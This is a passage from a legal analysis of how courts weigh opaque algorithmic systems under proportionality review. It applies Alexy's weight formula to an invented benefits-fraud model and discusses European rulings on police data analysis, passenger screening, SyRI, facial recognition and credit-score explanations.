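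The result, *W*, is the weight of the right relative to the aim. If it is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure passes. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate.

The intensity numbers double at each step because Alexy thinks a right gains force disproportionately as interference with it becomes more serious. He also offers a finer nine-step scale from 1 to 256, on which life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street gives a *W* of 256. The reliability scale follows three levels of scrutiny that the Constitutional Court distinguished in 1979: intensive review, a check for plausibility and a check for evident error.

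### What the cannabis ruling implied

In 1994 the Constitutional Court upheld Germany's criminal ban on cannabis. It accepted that nobody knew for certain whether the ban was suitable and necessary to prevent the dangers of the drug, but it considered the legislature's assumptions "maintainable", which was enough. In Alexy's terms, *R₂* was 1/2. The ban certainly restricted people's liberty, so *R₁* was 1. Alexy assumes equal abstract weights. Even if protecting public health was as important as the scale allows, the formula becomes

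$$W = \frac{I_1 \times 1}{4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{I_1}{2}$$

Since the Court upheld the ban, *W* cannot have been more than 1, and *I₁* cannot have been more than 2. So the Court must have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference.

Many people would call a ban enforced by prison sentences a serious interference. The Court made its lower rating easier to defend by expecting prosecutors to drop cases about small amounts for personal use. If the Court had rated the interference as serious, *W* would have been 2, and plausible assumptions would not have been enough. The result therefore depended on the rating, but the formula can't determine which rating is right.

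### Balancing the benefits model

No court or scholar is known to have used the formula to decide how much interpretability evidence a deployer needs, so applying it to the benefits authority is an inference. Interpretability evidence would mainly affect *R₂*. Such evidence can make it more certain that the model achieves its aim, for instance by showing that the model picks claims for reasons connected with wrong payment and hasn't just learned past investigators' habits.

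Suppose the claimants' privacy and the protection of public money have equal abstract weights. It is certain that the investigations intrude on people, so *R₁* is 1.

| Interference | Importance of the aim | Evidence that the model works | *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (2) | 4 | Reliable (1) | 0.5 | Passes |
| Moderate (2) | 4 | Plausible (1/2) | 1 | Stalemate |
| Serious (4) | 4 | Plausible (1/2) | 2 | Fails |
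| Serious (4) | 4 | Reliable (1) | 1 | Stalemate |
| Serious (4) | 2 | Reliable (1) | 2 | Fails |

Opacity can turn a moderate interference into a serious one because it makes the selection hard to contest. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about complex algorithms in its 2023 judgment on police data analysis. An authority with an opaque model and merely plausible evidence could therefore fall in the third row. Either better evidence or a model that is easier to contest would get it to a stalemate, but it would need both to pass clearly.

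Under these assumptions, the authority avoids failing only if

$$R_2 \ge \frac{I_1}{I_2}$$

For an aim of importance 4, a light interference requires only evidence that is not evidently false, a moderate one requires plausible evidence, and a serious one requires reliable evidence. For an aim of importance 2, a serious interference would require an *R₂* of 2, which is impossible. Even perfect knowledge of how the model works wouldn't justify the interference, because the aim isn't important enough.

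The outcome of a stalemate depends on who has the benefit of the doubt. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, explains that the discretion belongs to the body whose decision is under review and that the court may not substitute its own preference. The state must avoid acting disproportionately, but it doesn't have to show that its aim outweighs the right. Borowski's main example is a parliament that sets emission limits for power plants. He adds that a hurried decision by a few members deserves less deference than one reached after thorough debate. By the same reasoning, an authority that bought a model without asking how often it was right has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt.

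### How important the aim really is

*I₂* measures what the aim would lose without this particular interference, so the authority can't justify a 4 just by saying that fighting fraud is very important. If its only alternative were to pick 5,000 claims at random, it would find about 100 wrongly paid ones instead of 1,500, and a 4 might be fair. If it could use the interpretable model instead, it would find only 50 fewer than the 1,500, which looks like a light loss.

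To compare like with like, the court should then also count only the additional harm of using the opaque model. Claimants lose the chance to see why the model picked them, but 50 fewer people go through a needless investigation. If the court rates the net harm as moderate and the gain as light, *W* is at least 2. A deployer can therefore narrowly win at the necessity step and lose at the balancing step, both because its model is only slightly better.

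Equal abstract weights may also favor the authority too much. Petersen, in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, notes that states sometimes restrict rights for public purposes that don't have constitutional rank, and doubts that the right and the purpose should then have equal abstract weights. If privacy had an abstract weight of 4 and saving public money a weight of 2, every *W* in the table would double. A moderate interference would then need reliable evidence just to reach a stalemate. *Reply to Alexy Critique*, a chapter defending a separate balancing formula for the internet, argues against Alexy that one right can have several abstract weights at the same time.

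### Whether opacity counts twice

In the third row of the table, opacity raises *I₁* from 2 to 4 and lowers *R₂* from 1 to 1/2, which together multiply *W* by four. The authority could reasonably object that the court is counting the same fact against it twice.

But counting both effects is legitimate because each can occur without the other. If the provider let a court-appointed expert inspect the model in confidence, the court might become certain that the model works, while claimants would still know nothing about why it picked them. *R₂* would rise and *I₁* would stay the same. Conversely, the authority could show claimants their inputs and let them test corrections without measuring how many wrongly paid claims the model finds. That would reduce *I₁* but do little for *R₂*.

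Calling the interference serious because nobody knows whether the model works would count that uncertainty twice, since *R₂* already covers it. A court should be able to explain the higher rating by what opacity does to the claimants, such as leaving them unable to correct a mistake. Double counting is also a risk when claimants rely on several rights at once, such as privacy and protection against discrimination. Borowski, citing Alexy, allows courts to add the weights of several principles only to the extent that the principles don't overlap.

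### Whether testing could replace explanation

*R₂* depends on how certain a premise is, regardless of how the authority established it. Behavioural testing can therefore raise *R₂* too, and it is the better method for establishing the basic premise that the model identifies claims that were wrongly paid.

Suppose investigators check all 5,000 flagged claims and find 1,500 wrongly paid. They also check 2,000 random claims from the other 95,000 and find 10. This suggests the model missed about 475, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 230 to 870, so it caught between 63% and 87% of all wrongly paid claims. Checking 5,000 claims at random would have caught about 5%. Explaining the model's internals could hardly provide such strong evidence that it works.

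The results apply only to conditions like those of the test, however. A model might do well mainly because one local office makes a lot of payment errors. Once the office improves, most of the benefit disappears, but the model may continue to flag people who live nearby. In an explainable boosting machine, an analyst could see the large contribution from that office. Testers with an opaque model could discover this by checking other offices separately, but they would have to think of doing so. Interpretability evidence is therefore most useful for predicting whether good results will last, and an authority without it should at least repeat its tests regularly.

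Testing also doesn't make the selection easier for a claimant to contest. If the interference is serious because of opacity, excellent test results would only move the authority from the third row of the table to the fourth, which is a stalemate.

A court has less reason to accept merely plausible evidence from this authority than it had in the cannabis case. The legislature could not test what would happen to public health without the ban, but the authority can test its model on a few thousand claims. *Epistemic constitutionalism* (2025) argues that every step of the proportionality test depends on a factual premise that is easy to neglect, and that judges should state who must prove it and to what standard.

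### When ignorance helps the authority

The formula has an awkward consequence for harms that nobody has measured. Suppose it is plausible, but not established, that the model's wrongful flags fall mostly on one nationality, which would make the interference serious. If the court treats this uncertainty as a reason to set *R₁* at 1/2, and the evidence that the model works is also merely plausible, the result is

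$$W = \frac{4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

With proof of the discrimination, *W* would be 2. The authority would do better by never testing for it.

Duarte (2026), in *Una vez más*, asks why doubt about how serious an interference is should always make it count for less, when the real loss could just as well be greater. He also objects that the formula lets a measure compensate for breaking one of Alexy's laws. A serious loss for a moderate gain violates the first law, but the measure still passes if *R₁* is 1/4 and *R₂* is 1, because *W* is then 0.5.

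Duarte proposes two separate tests, both of which the measure must pass:

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{loss}} \ge 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{certainty}}{\text{loss}} \ge 1$$

The certainty requirement covers the facts about both the gain and the loss, so not knowing whether the model discriminates counts against the authority. This approach seems clearly better for AI systems, because the deployer is usually the one who could have found out. Courts that prefer Alexy's formula could get much the same result by leaving *R₁* at 1 unless the authority produces evidence that the harm is smaller than it appears.

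If certainty is scored as 4, 2 or 1, Duarte's tests give similar results for the benefits model. A serious interference fails if the evidence is merely plausible, and it fails whatever the evidence if the aim has importance 2. The stalemates in the table pass the tests because Duarte sees the two laws as limits on discretion, not as a way to decide which side should prevail.

### Whether judges can weigh such things at all

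Many critics reject balancing altogether. Habermas thinks there are no rational standards for it, so judges weigh arbitrarily or follow custom without reflection. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink says balancing ultimately rests on subjective evaluations. Tsakyrakis (2009), in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, calls proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. In *Total Freedom*, he suggests that judges like it because it calms their anxiety about their legitimacy.

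Much of this criticism stems from incommensurability, the lack of a common measure for the things on each side. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The benefits model raises the same problem, because there is no obvious way to weigh 1,500 corrected payments against 3,500 people investigated for nothing.

Alexy replies that judges don't have to compare such things directly. They compare how important each is under the constitution, which people can argue about rationally. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, thinks constitutional values are more like the fruit of his title, which shoppers compare by price, than like lines and rocks. He claims only that balancing leads to one rational answer in some cases, not all. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, replying to Tsakyrakis, add that judges still need moral arguments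 to justify the ratings they put into the formula.

These replies work well for easy cases such as the tobacco ruling of 1997, where few people would dispute that the health warnings were a light interference for a weighty reason. The replies are less reassuring for AI systems, because reasonable judges could disagree about whether an unexplained fraud investigation is a moderate or a serious interference, and the outcome may depend on that rating.

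The arithmetic is open to a more specific objection. Multiplying and dividing make sense only if the numbers express real ratios, so that a serious interference is in fact twice as bad as a moderate one. Petersen points out that Alexy himself concedes nobody can measure constitutional values this way, and that an arbitrary choice of scale can therefore decide the result. (The legal scholar Thomas Riehm similarly complains that the scale is not transparent and that the method violates rules of arithmetic.)

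The second row of the benefits table, with a moderate interference, an important aim and plausible evidence, shows that Petersen is right:

| Values for light, moderate and serious | *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 | Fails |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 | Stalemate |
| 1, 3, 9 | 0.67 | Passes |

Borowski answers that the numbers only illustrate judgments made in words, and that three rough grades are almost as easy to justify as a simple ranking. That answer is good when the result depends only on the ranking, but here the result depends on the numbers.

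The other four results in the benefits table stay the same on any scale that ranks serious above moderate. A serious interference for a moderately important aim always fails. When the interference is as serious as the aim is important, any shortfall in the evidence for the aim defeats the interference, whatever number stands for "plausible". An authority whose model interferes seriously with people's rights therefore can't defend the model by attacking Alexy's choice of numbers. But a court that faces a moderate interference and plausible evidence shouldn't claim that the formula settles the case.

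Möller (2012), in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics*, warns against confusing Alexy's theory of proportionality with the principle itself. Courts balanced long before Alexy published his formula and could continue without it. Critics also need an alternative, and Schlink's is for judges to stop after the necessity step and leave the weighing to elected politicians. An opaque model that found 50 more wrongly paid claims than any milder alternative would then be lawful however badly it treated people.

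Petersen finds Schlink's democratic argument partly plausible, because voters can remove a legislature whose choices they dislike. But he notes that politics tends to neglect minorities and favour influential lobbies, so courts that are supposed to correct this need an effective way to do it. People suspected of benefit fraud are unlikely to have much political influence. The democratic argument is also weaker when a court is reviewing an official's choice of software, because no parliament has voted on it.

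## How courts have weighed systems that could not be checked

Between 2018 and 2023, the CJEU and courts in Germany, France, the Netherlands and England each reviewed the use of automated systems that outsiders could not properly check. Each had to decide how much this opacity mattered, and their demands ranged from a narrower statute to a test for racial bias.

### Police data analysis in Germany

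In 2017, the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and renamed it hessenDATA. It links previously separate police databases so that officers can search them together and find connections between people. Besides criminal records, the data included the contents of seized phones and a case management system that listed witnesses, people who had filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to the platform, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of those, they wanted to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen. Two groups of complainants challenged the Hesse law that allowed this and a nearly identical law in Hamburg, which the police there had never used.

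The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. The Court dealt with the early steps of the proportionality test in a few sentences. It found that preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the powers were suitable. It also found them necessary, because automated analysis could produce intelligence that the police could not get as effectively by less intrusive means. Hesse's government had explained that police data had become too large and varied for conventional searches. The Court doesn't seem to have asked how often the platform had led officers to a real threat or to an innocent person.

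The powers failed at the balancing step. The Court held that the police may interfere this seriously with the right only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as life or the security of the state, and only if specific facts point to an identifiable danger. The two laws let the police act before there were such facts, and barely limited the data or methods they could use.

Opacity made the interference more serious (in Alexy's formula, it would raise *I₁*). The Court reasoned that complex algorithms can be difficult to scrutinise, and that individuals and oversight bodies can't do their work if nobody can find and correct errors. It was particularly worried about self-learning systems, which may develop their own profiles of suspects and depart from what people programmed. The police may use them only with "special procedural safeguards". A statute that allows data analysis before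 there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

Better evidence about the software would probably not have changed the outcome for either law. Hesse described a police practice somewhat narrower than its law, and the Court heard in detail that current technology could not do everything the laws permitted, but it replied that the seriousness of the interference depends on what the law allows. Hamburg had changed "data analysis" to "data interpretation" in its statute, mainly to signal that no self-learning algorithm would evaluate content, but the Court held that the new word did not set a clear enough limit. The Court would presumably have given the same answer to an expert report showing that officers could trace every result in hessenDATA, since the law would have let the police switch to an opaque system later. The legislatures could have kept the powers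 constitutional by requiring an identifiable danger, or by writing tight limits on data and methods into the statute.

Suppose the invented benefits authority shows that its current model is an explainable boosting machine that anyone can plot. If claimants challenge a statute that allows any kind of model, a court following the German reasoning would assess the most intrusive model the authority could lawfully use. The readable model would help only if the law required the authority to use it.

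### Safeguards that the German court left open

The Court did not define the special safeguards that self-learning systems need. It said that officers must justify in writing why they analyse particular datasets, and that data protection officers could carry out random checks. It added that more complex software might require laws under which the state monitors its performance over time, but said that the details were not part of the case. The question closest to interpretability was whether the existing safeguards were adequate for AI. The Court had already declined to examine it on procedural grounds, because the complainants had not sufficiently shown how those safeguards might violate fundamental rights.

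The Court's temporary order gives some idea of what it considers useful. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court let Hesse keep using its power until September 2023 at the latest, under stricter conditions. In each case, somebody had to confirm in writing that the conditions were met and that the data were specifically suitable for preventing the expected crime. The order therefore required a justification for what went into the system, but no explanation of its output.

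Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new federal and state laws in response to the ruling. Bäuerle adds that the Court had likewise asked for improvements without rejecting the method altogether in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the data powers of security authorities.

Two of the new laws are now before the Court. The GFF, a Berlin organisation that brings test cases on fundamental rights and supported the earlier complaints, challenged Hesse's revised law in June 2024 and Bavaria's police law in July 2025, and its *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists both cases as pending. The GFF objects that Hesse's legislature left essential rules to the police, and that Bavaria's platform, which also uses Gotham, can draw in people who gave the police no reason to investigate them. Complainants can challenge such laws directly because the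 analysis is secret and people may never learn that it affected them, GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz explains in Kurz and Eickstädt's interview *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026). They only have to show that the analysis is fairly likely to affect them.

The Court could use these cases to say what the special safeguards are, but it may not. In February 2026 it declined to hear a third complaint, from 2022, about North Rhine-Westphalia, after the state extensively amended its law in late 2025. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, thinks that police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk systems under the AI Act, but that the constitutional limits on them are still open in many respects.

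### Air passengers and human review

An EU directive of 2016 requires airlines to send a national passenger information unit the reservation data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. Computers compare the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff review each match before passing it on. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

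In June 2022, the CJEU held that the system interfered seriously with the rights to private life and data protection, but it upheld the directive by reading strict limits into it. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six people the computers identified. The CJEU thought this limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, since it had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. Given so many errors, however, the court said that suitability "essentially depends" on whether the human review works properly.

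By that standard, the benefits model would easily pass the suitability step if officials reviewed its flags properly. It wrongly flags 3,500 of 5,000 people, or 70%, compared with at least 83% for the passenger system. At later steps, however, the comparison makes the authority's case look stronger than it is, because the CJEU was weighing the prevention of terrorism and serious crime.

The CJEU also ruled out machine learning that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. Its main reason was textual, since criteria that a system can rewrite by itself are not "pre-determined". It added that AI can be so opaque that nobody understands why a program produced a match. Reviewers would then have little to assess, and passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy, especially if they suspected discrimination.

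It is unclear how the ruling applies to a model that is trained once and then left unchanged. A passenger information unit could argue that such a model's criteria are fixed in advance, but the warning about opacity applies equally to it. The CJEU also requires the criteria to target people who might reasonably be suspected, to take account of circumstances pointing towards innocence, and not to discriminate indirectly. A unit that can't interpret its own model would struggle to show that its criteria meet these requirements. The ruling therefore probably excludes most opaque models in practice, though the CJEU didn't say so.

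The judgment is especially useful because the CJEU spelled out who must be able to check what:

- The reviewers need objective criteria for deciding whether a match really points to a suspect and whether the processing discriminates. The unit must document its processing.
- The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria or programs themselves at this stage.
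- A court that reviews a decision must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs operate. So must the passenger, except where state security is at risk.
- The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority may investigate them too.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the directive is valid only if the authorities interpret their powers restrictively. A deployer that could not give the reviewers and the court this information would therefore be acting outside the directive.

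Human review is the weak point. The error figures show that reviewers reject most matches, which is better than accepting them all. But the figures don't show how many of the accepted matches are wrong, or how many real suspects reviewers dismiss. Experiments on other tasks have found that people often miss a model's mistakes, even when given explanations. If suitability depends on the review, a court should want evidence of how well reviewers perform, but the CJEU asked only for rules and documentation.

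### What nobody could establish about SyRI

The Dutch judges who reviewed the SyRI fraud-detection system in 2020 heard conflicting accounts of what it was. The claimants, several civil society groups and two individuals, said it used deep learning and data mining on large groups of citizens. The Dutch state said it compared existing records using a simple decision tree. The Council of State, an official advisory body, had linked SyRI to self-learning systems in published advice, and the government had replied that this was a mistake.

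The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not tell whether the state's description of SyRI was correct. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could otherwise adapt their behaviour, and it had given the court no other information that the judges could verify. The judges accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it. The German court later took a similar approach when it looked at what the law permitted.

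The secrecy also affected how serious the interference was. SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data. A risk report could stay in the register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could learn of it on request, but nobody had to tell the person individually that it existed. The judges held that a report significantly affected the person's private life even though, as the state pointed out, it could not be the only basis for enforcement.

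The Hague District Court decided the SyRI case on whether the legislation struck the fair balance that Article 8 of the European Convention requires, which corresponds to the balancing step of a proportionality test. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges call the system "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and hold that a state that introduces new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. Human Rights Watch (2020) notes that they were not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the risk model worked.

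If the state described SyRI truthfully, the model was interpretable, and the state lost partly because outsiders could not inspect it. The case is therefore a poor precedent for claims about the inner workings of neural networks, but a better one for the burden of proof, because the state withheld evidence it had and then could not rely on its own description of the system. The state might have done better if it had shown the judges the model and an independent audit of the model's errors. People would still not have known about the reports on them, so disclosure to the court alone may not have been enough.

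According to ESCR-Net, the court declined to order the state to disclose the risk models it had used. The claimants therefore won without learning how SyRI selected people. In April 2020, the government announced it would not appeal.

### French limits on algorithms that revise themselves

France's Constitutional Council came closest to demanding an explanation of each decision. In 2018, it reviewed a data protection bill that allowed public authorities to make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm. Senators argued that authorities would give up their power to decide, because they might no longer know the rules that self-learning algorithms applied. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council asked whether the legislature had provided adequate guarantees and found that it had, without working through the four steps of the proportionality test.

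One guarantee was that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to her. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. It also noted that authorities may not fully automate a decision if they have to keep the algorithm's operating principles secret. Anyone who appeals to the authority must get a new decision that doesn't rest solely on the algorithm.

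If courts applied the duty to explain in detail literally, it would rule out many models that never change after training. An authority that uses a large neural network may control every update and still be unable to explain how the network reached a particular result. A court might reasonably doubt that SHAP values explain in detail how the authority treated the person.

The rule is much easier to avoid than to satisfy, because it covers only decisions based entirely on an algorithm. In 2020, the Council considered the use of algorithms by some universities to help rank applicants before a committee decided whom to admit. It allowed the universities to keep the committee's deliberations confidential, but required them to publish afterwards their criteria and how far they had relied on algorithms. The benefits authority could argue that its case is closer to this one, because its officials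 investigate before anyone loses money.

France's national family benefits fund scores recipients by the risk that it is overpaying them, and uses the scores to choose whom to check. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop this. La Quadrature had obtained the code of two older versions of the model. Both used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so the group could see that a low income, unemployment or an address in a poor neighbourhood raised a person's score. The model's interpretability gave its critics the evidence for a discrimination claim. That is arguably the purpose of interpretability, but it also gives a deployer who expects a lawsuit a reason to keep the model secret.

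### Facial recognition in Cardiff

In England and Wales, the leading case is *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had mounted cameras on vans and used software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The software may have scanned about 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. If it found a possible match, an officer looked at the two pictures before anyone intervened. The system deleted the data of people who did not match almost immediately. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice in Cardiff and complained that their use violated his right to private life.

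The Court of Appeal held that this use was proportionate because the benefits were potentially great and the effect on Bridges was negligible. Bridges argued that the court should also count the effect on everyone else who walked past. The court replied that a very slight impact doesn't carry more weight because many people experience it. The German court, however, treats the number of people affected as one measure of how serious an interference is. An English court might therefore give less weight to the benefits authority's 3,500 needless investigations than a German court would, though an investigation is a much greater burden than a scan that lasts a fraction of a second.

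Bridges still won on other grounds. The police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference lacked a sufficient legal basis, and their data protection assessment was deficient. They had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes, because they had never tried to find out, themselves or through an independent tester, whether the software was biased. The manufacturer kept details of its training data commercially confidential, which the court called understandable, but it held that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

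Two of the force's answers failed. It said that an officer checked every match, but the judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. It also produced its own figures on the race and sex of people the software had matched. Those figures could not reveal a bias without the race and sex of everyone the cameras had scanned, which the system had deleted to protect people's privacy. A deployer that wants to prove its system is fair may therefore need to run a separate test with volunteers.

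The police later did this through the National Physical Laboratory, which tested the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police in 2023. At the setting the laboratory recommended, it found no statistically significant difference in wrong matches between ethnic groups or between the sexes, but at lower settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. Behavioural testing could answer the court's question about bias without anyone explaining how the software recognises a face. The answer applies only to the recommended setting, so a force that changes the setting needs a new test.

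Newer litigation has returned to the question of discretion. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, after its cameras wrongly matched him. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy, arguing mainly that it left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras. A court can decide that point without any evidence about the software.

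### What each court wanted somebody to check

The five courts wanted different people to be able to check different things.

| Court | Explanation to the person | Checks by a court or overseer | Role of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Constitutional Court | Left open | Written reasons, random checks, perhaps monitoring of performance | Can make the interference milder |
| CJEU | How the criteria and programs work | Full access to the criteria | Essential |
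| Hague District Court | Its absence counted against the state | A model that others can verify | Did not save the system |
| French Constitutional Council | Detailed, if the decision is fully automated | Courts can demand the algorithm's characteristics | Reconsideration on appeal |
| Court of Appeal, England | Not at issue | A test for bias | Not enough for the equality duty |

Only the French Council clearly required an explanation of how the algorithm treated an individual. The CJEU required less, because a general description of the criteria might tell a passenger enough to decide whether to sue. Most of the courts cared more about whether someone independent could verify the system, which that person may be able to do through behavioural testing, the code or a confidential inspection. None of the five accepted human review as a complete answer to opacity. Even the CJEU, which relied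 most on human review, combined it with access for courts and overseers.

The courts in Karlsruhe, Luxembourg and Paris all singled out systems that learn or revise their own rules, but this is an imprecise way to identify opaque systems. Rotterdam's welfare model would have been just as hard to read if nobody had ever retrained it, while an explainable boosting machine that updated itself every night would still produce curves that an official could plot. The separate problem with self-revision is that earlier tests may no longer describe the current system. A deployer with a fixed but opaque model will rely on the wording of these rulings, while its opponents will rely on the reasons behind them. The German court gave the opponents some support when it said that even a fixed program can be largely beyond scrutiny for its users and the people it affects.

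These cases also show where evidence about a system is most likely to matter. None of the systems failed the suitability step. The German and Dutch laws failed at balancing, while the CJEU relied mainly on strict necessity to narrow what the directive allowed. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and courts differ in which step they emphasize. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, observed in 2007 that his old court usually decides at the balancing step and Canada's Supreme Court at the necessity step. *Proportionality in Action* (2020), a comparative study of courts in six countries edited by Mordechai Kremnitzer, Talya Steiner and Andrej Lang, also found that the weight given to each step varies by country. A deployer in Germany should probably expect opacity to count as part of the harm, while one in Canada should be readier to explain why it did not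 choose a milder system.

None of the five judgments depended on whether a more readable model would have worked as well. The German court compared automated analysis with other ways to find the same intelligence, but did not compare one kind of software with another. Claimants who presented an interpretable model that was nearly as accurate would therefore be making an argument that these courts have neither accepted nor rejected.

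## Weighing an explanation against trade secrets, security and cost

The judges in those cases mostly had to decide whether a state could use an opaque system at all. More often, someone wants to know why a system turned them down, and the company or authority replies that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, help people cheat or take too much work. A court that considers such a reply is reviewing the duty to explain, so it has to weigh what the person would learn against what the deployer would lose.

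### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a customer, identified as CK, who was denied a phone contract worth only €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", and it argued in court that a trade secret entitled it to say no more.

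In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the firm had broken the GDPR. The firm still told CK nothing new, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. CK sued again. This time the Vienna Administrative Court had to say exactly what the firm owed her, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
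- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the firm gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, which would require the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment was apparently that she could not pay €10 a month.

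The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the firm used, and the firm must provide it even if its calculations are complex. If the real assessment differed from the one the firm showed her, it must also explain the difference.

But the firm can't satisfy the duty by handing over its algorithm. The CJEU reasoned that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the firm could instead tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result, but left the Viennese court to decide whether that would be enough. This simpler option is more or less a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term. The CJEU didn't discuss who would choose which changes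 to report.

The word "actually" in the judgment may matter more than the hint about counterfactuals. It seems to require an explanation to be considerably faithful to the model, although the term "faithfulness" doesn't appear in the judgment. A LIME explanation describes a simple approximation of the model, so a firm that offers one would struggle to show that it describes the principles actually applied. The firm would have a stronger case with a counterfactual that it had verified by running the real model.

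Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the data protection authority or a court has to weigh the interests in each case. A firm therefore has to give the disputed material to that authority or court. The same applies to other people's personal data, and secrecy can't justify telling the person who requested access nothing at all.

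The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. The CJEU did not expressly give her that right, nor did it adopt the expert's list. This seems defensible, because CK could understand the decision from a few plain sentences about her data, but anyone checking those sentences would need the formula and other people's scores, which are much closer to what the firm wants to protect. The judgment's weakness is that it doesn't say when the authority or court must examine that material. A firm that claims no trade secret and sends a false explanation will not be caught unless the recipient becomes suspicious and complains.

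### What SCHUFA has to explain

In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had to decide how much detail a credit bureau must give people about their scores. Four people had asked the credit bureau SCHUFA about theirs. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), SCHUFA had already sent them the data it held and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, in tables that included the estimated probability that they would pay and a risk rating for each type of data. The four wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these figures.

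SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which had ruled against it in 2025, must hear the cases again. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons nevertheless require SCHUFA to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, if the score was decisive for a business's dealings with the person. SCHUFA can't refuse by claiming in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must reword two requests that were too vague.

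SCHUFA's six types of data include past payment defaults, recent credit activity and the length of a person's credit history. Underneath them, the system was much more detailed. Blasek (2025) puts the number of criteria at more than 250 and notes that people learned roughly how the calculation worked, for example that it was a "logistic regression", but not which items counted for how much. If the score is a logistic regression, SCHUFA could add up the contributions within each type:

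$$z=\beta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{6} g_k \qquad\qquad g_k=\sum_{j \in k}\beta_j x_j$$

Here *z* is the number that the model converts into a probability of payment, $x_j$ is a person's value for criterion *j*, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and $g_k$ is the total for one type of data. Six totals would tell someone that her short credit history hurt her more than her credit card applications did. They could also hide something, because a helpful and a harmful criterion of the same type cancel out. (This is only one possible way to comply, and nothing in Rijo's account suggests that the court prescribed a calculation.)

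SCHUFA's worry about its formula has some substance, because people can compare their letters. The invented lender from earlier calculates its score as *a* × income + *b* × income × years in the job, and wants to keep *a* and *b* secret. Suppose two rejected applicants each earn €2,000. One has been in her job for one year and scored 24, and the other has been in his for three years and scored 32. If they know the form of the calculation, they can work out the rest:

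$$2a+2b=24 \qquad 2a+6b=32 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad b=2,\; a=10$$

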